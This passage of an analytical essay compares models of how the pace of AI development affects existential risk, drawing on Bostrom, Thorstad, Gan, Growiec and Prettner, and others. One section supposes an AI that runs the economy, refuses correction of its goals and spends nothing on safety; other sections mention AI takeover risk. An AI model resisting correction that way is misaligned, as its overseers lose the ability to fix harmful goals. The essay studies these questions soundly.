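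If the model's planner counts only a twentieth of the loss from a catastrophe, as the government of a country with a twentieth of the world's people might, safety comes much later. With the simulation's numbers, safety spending starts about a century later than if the planner counted the whole loss, and the hazard rate peaks more than seven times as high. By a rough calculation, the chance of survival falls from 65 percent to 2 percent or less. Faster growth would still help, because this planner also spends more on safety as people get richer, but the chance of survival would be very low at any realistic growth rate.

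Shulman argues that military competition may lead a government that fears conquest to build dangerous weapons "no matter how high consumption levels are", and greater wealth lets it build more of them. In that case, growth would not lead to safety at all. If the hazard rate kept rising with technology, X would be infinite, and a speed-up would only make the catastrophe happen sooner.

Wealth seems to help with some dangers more than others. Rich countries have cleaned up much of their air and water, where voters could see the damage and their own government could act, but they have kept their nuclear weapons. AI is more like nuclear weapons than pollution, since companies and governments fear falling behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could cancel or reverse the benefits of growth, but they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Shulman's examples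 suggest that such a failure may be normal.

### Whether the time of perils will end

The time of perils hypothesis is the hope that danger is high now but will soon fall. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought humanity had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle that power. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect the danger to end. People think risk is high because of new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful.

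Thorstad shows why the length of the dangerous period matters. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, 33 percent for five and 11 percent for ten. If faster progress shortened the period from ten centuries to five, the chance of getting through would triple. But this helps humanity last only if something makes the world safe at the end of the period and the remaining risk is very low.

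Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. He considers whether greater unity among nations could do it. A government that represents 5 percent of the world's people would have at most about 20 times as much reason to protect humanity if it acted for everyone. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15 percent. Thorstad thinks the danger would have to fall by a factor of far more than 20. He may be too pessimistic, because a united world could also stop the arms races that cause much of the danger, though nations would have to unite first.

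He calls the economic argument one of the best for the hypothesis, though he has several doubts about it. One is that consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, while most people who worry about extinction blame technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner responded by making the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and they believe the new model addresses his criticism.

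Another of Thorstad's doubts still applies to the newer model. Spending more money does not always increase safety, and safety research can create new dangers. A system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, which is why Ord and others have argued against developing such a system. In the newer model, giving up enough consumption always reduces the danger. That is plausible for a ban on risky experiments, but less so for AI, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will behave as intended. Thorstad leaves open whether advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing other risks.

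### Growth that keeps raising the danger

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner examine what happens if nobody responds to the danger that growth creates. In one of their scenarios, AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy and pursues goals that people once considered good. Growth then turns out to have harmful side effects, such as pollution or the spread of deadly weapons, but the AI will not accept a correction to its goals and so spends nothing on safety.

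Growiec and Prettner let the hazard rate rise with the logarithm of consumption, so that when consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate grows by only the same small amount each year. Even so, X is infinite and extinction is certain. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is

√(π ÷ 2εg),

where ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the danger. With ε = 0.001 and growth of 5 percent a year, that is about 177 years. With growth of 20 percent a year, it is about 89. Growing four times as fast halves the time humanity has left.

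This is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner, because Growiec and Prettner expect that an AI that accepted corrections would respond to the danger, much as the planner does. They disagree about whether whoever controls the economy would notice the danger and spend resources to reduce it. Without that response, faster growth can only reduce how long humanity survives.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much danger a well-meaning planner would accept for faster growth. Suppose AI could raise growth from 1.75 percent a year to 30 percent, but might kill everyone immediately. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner would accept at most about a 0.3 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 1, the planner would accept 45 percent. The same assumption that makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spend on safety as society grows richer also makes this planner refuse almost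 any risk of extinction for the sake of growth.

The people who decide may be less cautious. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think these leaders' careers suggest an unusual willingness to take such risks. Competition may also push these leaders to go ahead when they would prefer to wait.

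## Choosing a pace without knowing whether the outcome is fixed

If the outcome is fixed, reaching it a year sooner usually matters about as much as one year of life, but a speed-up could matter far more if survival depends on the pace. Nobody knows which is true of AI, but people still have to choose a pace, and they can weigh the two possibilities by how likely they think each is.

### A formula for both possibilities

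The value of a speed-up is roughly

P × T + (1 − P) × D × V.

P is the chance that the outcome is fixed, and T is the value of the changed timing. D is how much the speed-up changes the chance of a good outcome if the outcome is not fixed, and V is how much better the good outcome is than the bad one.

Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that the outcome is fixed, and thinks the changed timing matters as much as one year of life at today's quality for everyone. If the outcome is contingent, they think the speed-up changes the odds of a future worth 10,000 such years by 0.1 percentage points. (All these numbers are invented.) The two parts are then

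- fixed: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9;
- contingent: 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1.0.

So the possibility that the outcome isn't fixed, which this person considers unlikely, counts slightly more than the possibility that it is. This reverses only if they are more than about 91 percent confident that it is fixed.

This does not settle whether they should go faster or slower, because both effects could be good or bad. A faster pace could bring cures sooner, or a tyranny. It might improve the odds of survival by shortening a dangerous period, or worsen them by leaving less time for safety research.

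| | Speed-up improves the odds | Speed-up worsens the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier date is good | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| Earlier date is bad | +0.1 | −1.9 |

Where the effects conflict, the totals are too close to zero to rely on. For example, the formula omits the value of the changed timing when the outcome is contingent, and including that value could cancel the −0.1.

Doubt about the direction of the effect also shrinks the contingent part. Suppose this person thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a faster pace worsens the odds by 0.1 points and a 40 percent chance that it improves them by the same amount. The expected change is a worsening of only 0.02 points, and the contingent part falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The contingent part would outweigh the effect on timing only if they were more than 95 percent sure of the direction. So finding out which way pace affects survival may be more useful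 than arguing about whether the outcome is 80 or 90 percent likely to be fixed.

### Small chances of very large stakes

In the example, the chance that the speed-up determines the outcome is 10 percent of 0.1 percent, or 1 in 10,000. Many people distrust arguments that multiply a small chance by an enormous benefit.

One reason is that the value we could assign to the future has no upper limit. If the future is worth 10 million years instead of 10,000, even someone 99.99 percent sure that the outcome is fixed would value the remaining 0.01 percent chance at 1,000 years. Almost no evidence that the outcome is fixed could then change the answer. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for following such calculations however small the chance becomes.

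The small chance is also a guess. No experiment can distinguish a 0.1-point change in humanity's odds from a 0.01-point change, even though the smaller figure would make the contingent part a tenth as large.

Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about decision-makers taking this literally. A government that did could excuse almost any harm by claiming a slight benefit to the distant future.

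But we shouldn't ignore every small chance. An American's chance of dying on the roads in a given year is a little over 1 in 10,000, and wearing a seat belt is still sensible. Small effects also add up. If a thousand companies each worsen the odds by a thousandth of a percentage point, together they worsen them by a full point. A 1 in 10,000 chance seems worth taking seriously when there is a specific reason to believe in it, but an invented one can't justify a large and certain harm.

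### Estimates of what delay would do

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), published three months before the release of ChatGPT, was an early attempt to quantify the effects of delaying superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. Each year of waiting would also expose humanity to about 0.003 percentage points of risk from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and natural disasters such as asteroids. Because the reduction in AI risk was about 300 times the added risk from waiting, even a delay of centuries could be worthwhile.

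Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put the risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8 percent this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. A safe superintelligence might protect people from these dangers, so delaying it could mean facing them without its help. If the 8 percent is spread evenly over the century, a year's delay adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk. At McAleese's rate of safety progress, the delay would still reduce total risk, but it would not if a year of research lowered the risk from AI by less than 0.08 points.

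The one-point figure was a guess, and McAleese said it was very uncertain. More recent work looks at how the benefit of waiting depends on circumstances.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that if people avoid an AI takeover, the 2035 future is 30 to 50 percent more valuable than the 2027 one and 55 to 90 percent more valuable than the 2045 one. The main problem with 2027 is a greater risk that a handful of people seize extreme power. With 2045, authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. The note also rates takeover as less likely on longer timelines, partly because society will have learned more by then.

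These figures do not measure what a deliberate delay would achieve. If AI arrives in 2035 because it was hard to build, its later progress will probably be slow too, which gives institutions time to respond. But if governments hold back AI that is easy to build, progress could be very fast once they lift the restrictions.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, presents the newest model for estimating how much delay safety would require. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and to delay AI by no more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. In the model, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

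Without new safety knowledge, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and the whole reduction about 17 months. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and in practice somewhat more, since the company also needs computing power to build the AI.

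Under one plan, the company does only safety research at first, then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples each year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use much of the rest for safety. If productivity is just high enough for this plan to fulfil both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But Gan takes the scenario's numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

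### Bostrom's case for speed

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might find cures for most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* what pace would be best for people already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

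Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. A launch then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

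The choice changes if people can wait while the technology becomes safer. In the basic model, it is best to launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by a tenth each year (r ≈ 0.105), this comes to about 19 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, another year of research removes five percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5 percent chance of dying first. At a risk of 10 percent, it removes only one point, and waiting costs more lives than it saves.

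The table gives the best waiting time in this basic model for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it falls fast.

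Bostrom then allows for the time it takes to build the system. He expects safety research to go fastest just after it is built, when researchers can study the system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. For about four months after the system is ready, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, then by 25 percent over the next year, and more slowly after that. Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and that people discount the future by 3 percent a year and are somewhat averse to risk.

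Bostrom summarises the general pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best pause is about nine months. If developers could also skip the five-year wait, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. The same holds at 50 percent, but at 80 percent they should take the full five years and then pause for more than two years.

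He does not think this settles policy, because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It could push research into secret military projects or to less cautious countries. AI could also advance explosively after the pause if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it.

### Leaving out future generations

In Bostrom's model, the only loss from extinction is the rest of the lives of people now alive. The 10,000 years of future in the earlier example do not count, except for the part those people would live to see.

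This matters a great deal to the result. Take the case where the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, so that the best wait is eight months. Suppose each person also values humanity's survival as much as their own 1,400 years of life. Adding this to the basic model lengthens the best wait to about seven years. If they value it ten times as much, the wait is nearly 28 years. (This ignores the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, which would shorten both waits.)

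Häggström objects most strongly to this exclusion, especially since Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations central to the study of existential risk. Bostrom says openly that he considers only existing people and leaves the wider question for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown its conclusion. He is also appalled that, under the model, launching immediately is sometimes the best choice even at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe. In the basic model, though, this happens only when waiting would not make the launch safer.

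Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want, because few of them would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people care about more than their own years of life, such as their children having happy lives and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later date, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

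He also said he would not endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth. It might be one theory in a "moral parliament", in which a person gives weight to several ethical theories, and he thinks it useful to study one at a time. He added that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it.

Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but as the commenter pointed out, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

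Bostrom's defence is reasonable for a philosophical exercise. The model usefully shows how much the old and the sick lose from delay, which discussions of the far future can easily overlook. But its result in favour of speed depends heavily on leaving out future people, so anyone who cares about them even moderately cannot use it to settle the pace.

### Hastening protection first

A society that doesn't know whether to speed up or slow down overall can still change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this as differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against them. The same idea applies to institutions such as courts and safety inspectors.

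Current proposals to pace AI are a social example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he is asking for limits on his own industry, though a rule that slowed every company might also protect the leading companies' position.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes three abilities that such a plan needs: making more capable AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back development when necessary. A country can improve the first two even if it fails at the third.

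Suppose that companies usually take ten years to find copper ore beneath a forest, while the government takes five to survey the wildlife and protect the most important habitat. The habitat is then protected before the companies find the ore. If AI cuts the search to two years but the survey still takes five, companies may build mining roads through the habitat before the government protects it. If the government also uses AI to identify species from sound recordings and satellite images, and finishes within 18 months, companies will know where they can't dig before they choose a site. Copper is mined sooner in both cases, but fewer species are lost if the survey speeds up too.

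Some technologies are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Safety researchers helped develop a way to train language models on human ratings of their answers, and the same method made chatbots much more useful and popular. It may have sped up the AI race as well as making the models better behaved.

### Whether competition would undo it

A determinist would reply that competition cancels these efforts. If one company slows down to do more safety research, another takes its customers, and if a country protects its forest, the mining company goes elsewhere.

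This objection is stronger against slowing a dangerous technology than against speeding up a protective one. A laboratory that publishes a cheap test for hidden flaws in AI systems doesn't have to give up its lead, and its rivals can use the test too. Subsidies for solar power worked much the same way, because other countries could buy the cheaper panels. But rivals may still ignore a safety measure that takes time or money, and a protective technology may come too late if the dangerous one is advancing quickly.

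How much the leading country in AI can slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates this lead at four to eight months, and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Writing for the same group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

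Amodei also wants a slower pace, but he thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland interprets him as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the risk very small.

Gan's model suggests why the two might disagree. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a year's delay leaves enough time to stay within the risk limit. If it is only 30 percent as productive, the necessary research takes at least 57 months, and development finishes more than three years late. A leader that waited that long alone would be overtaken, so it would need an agreement with its rivals.
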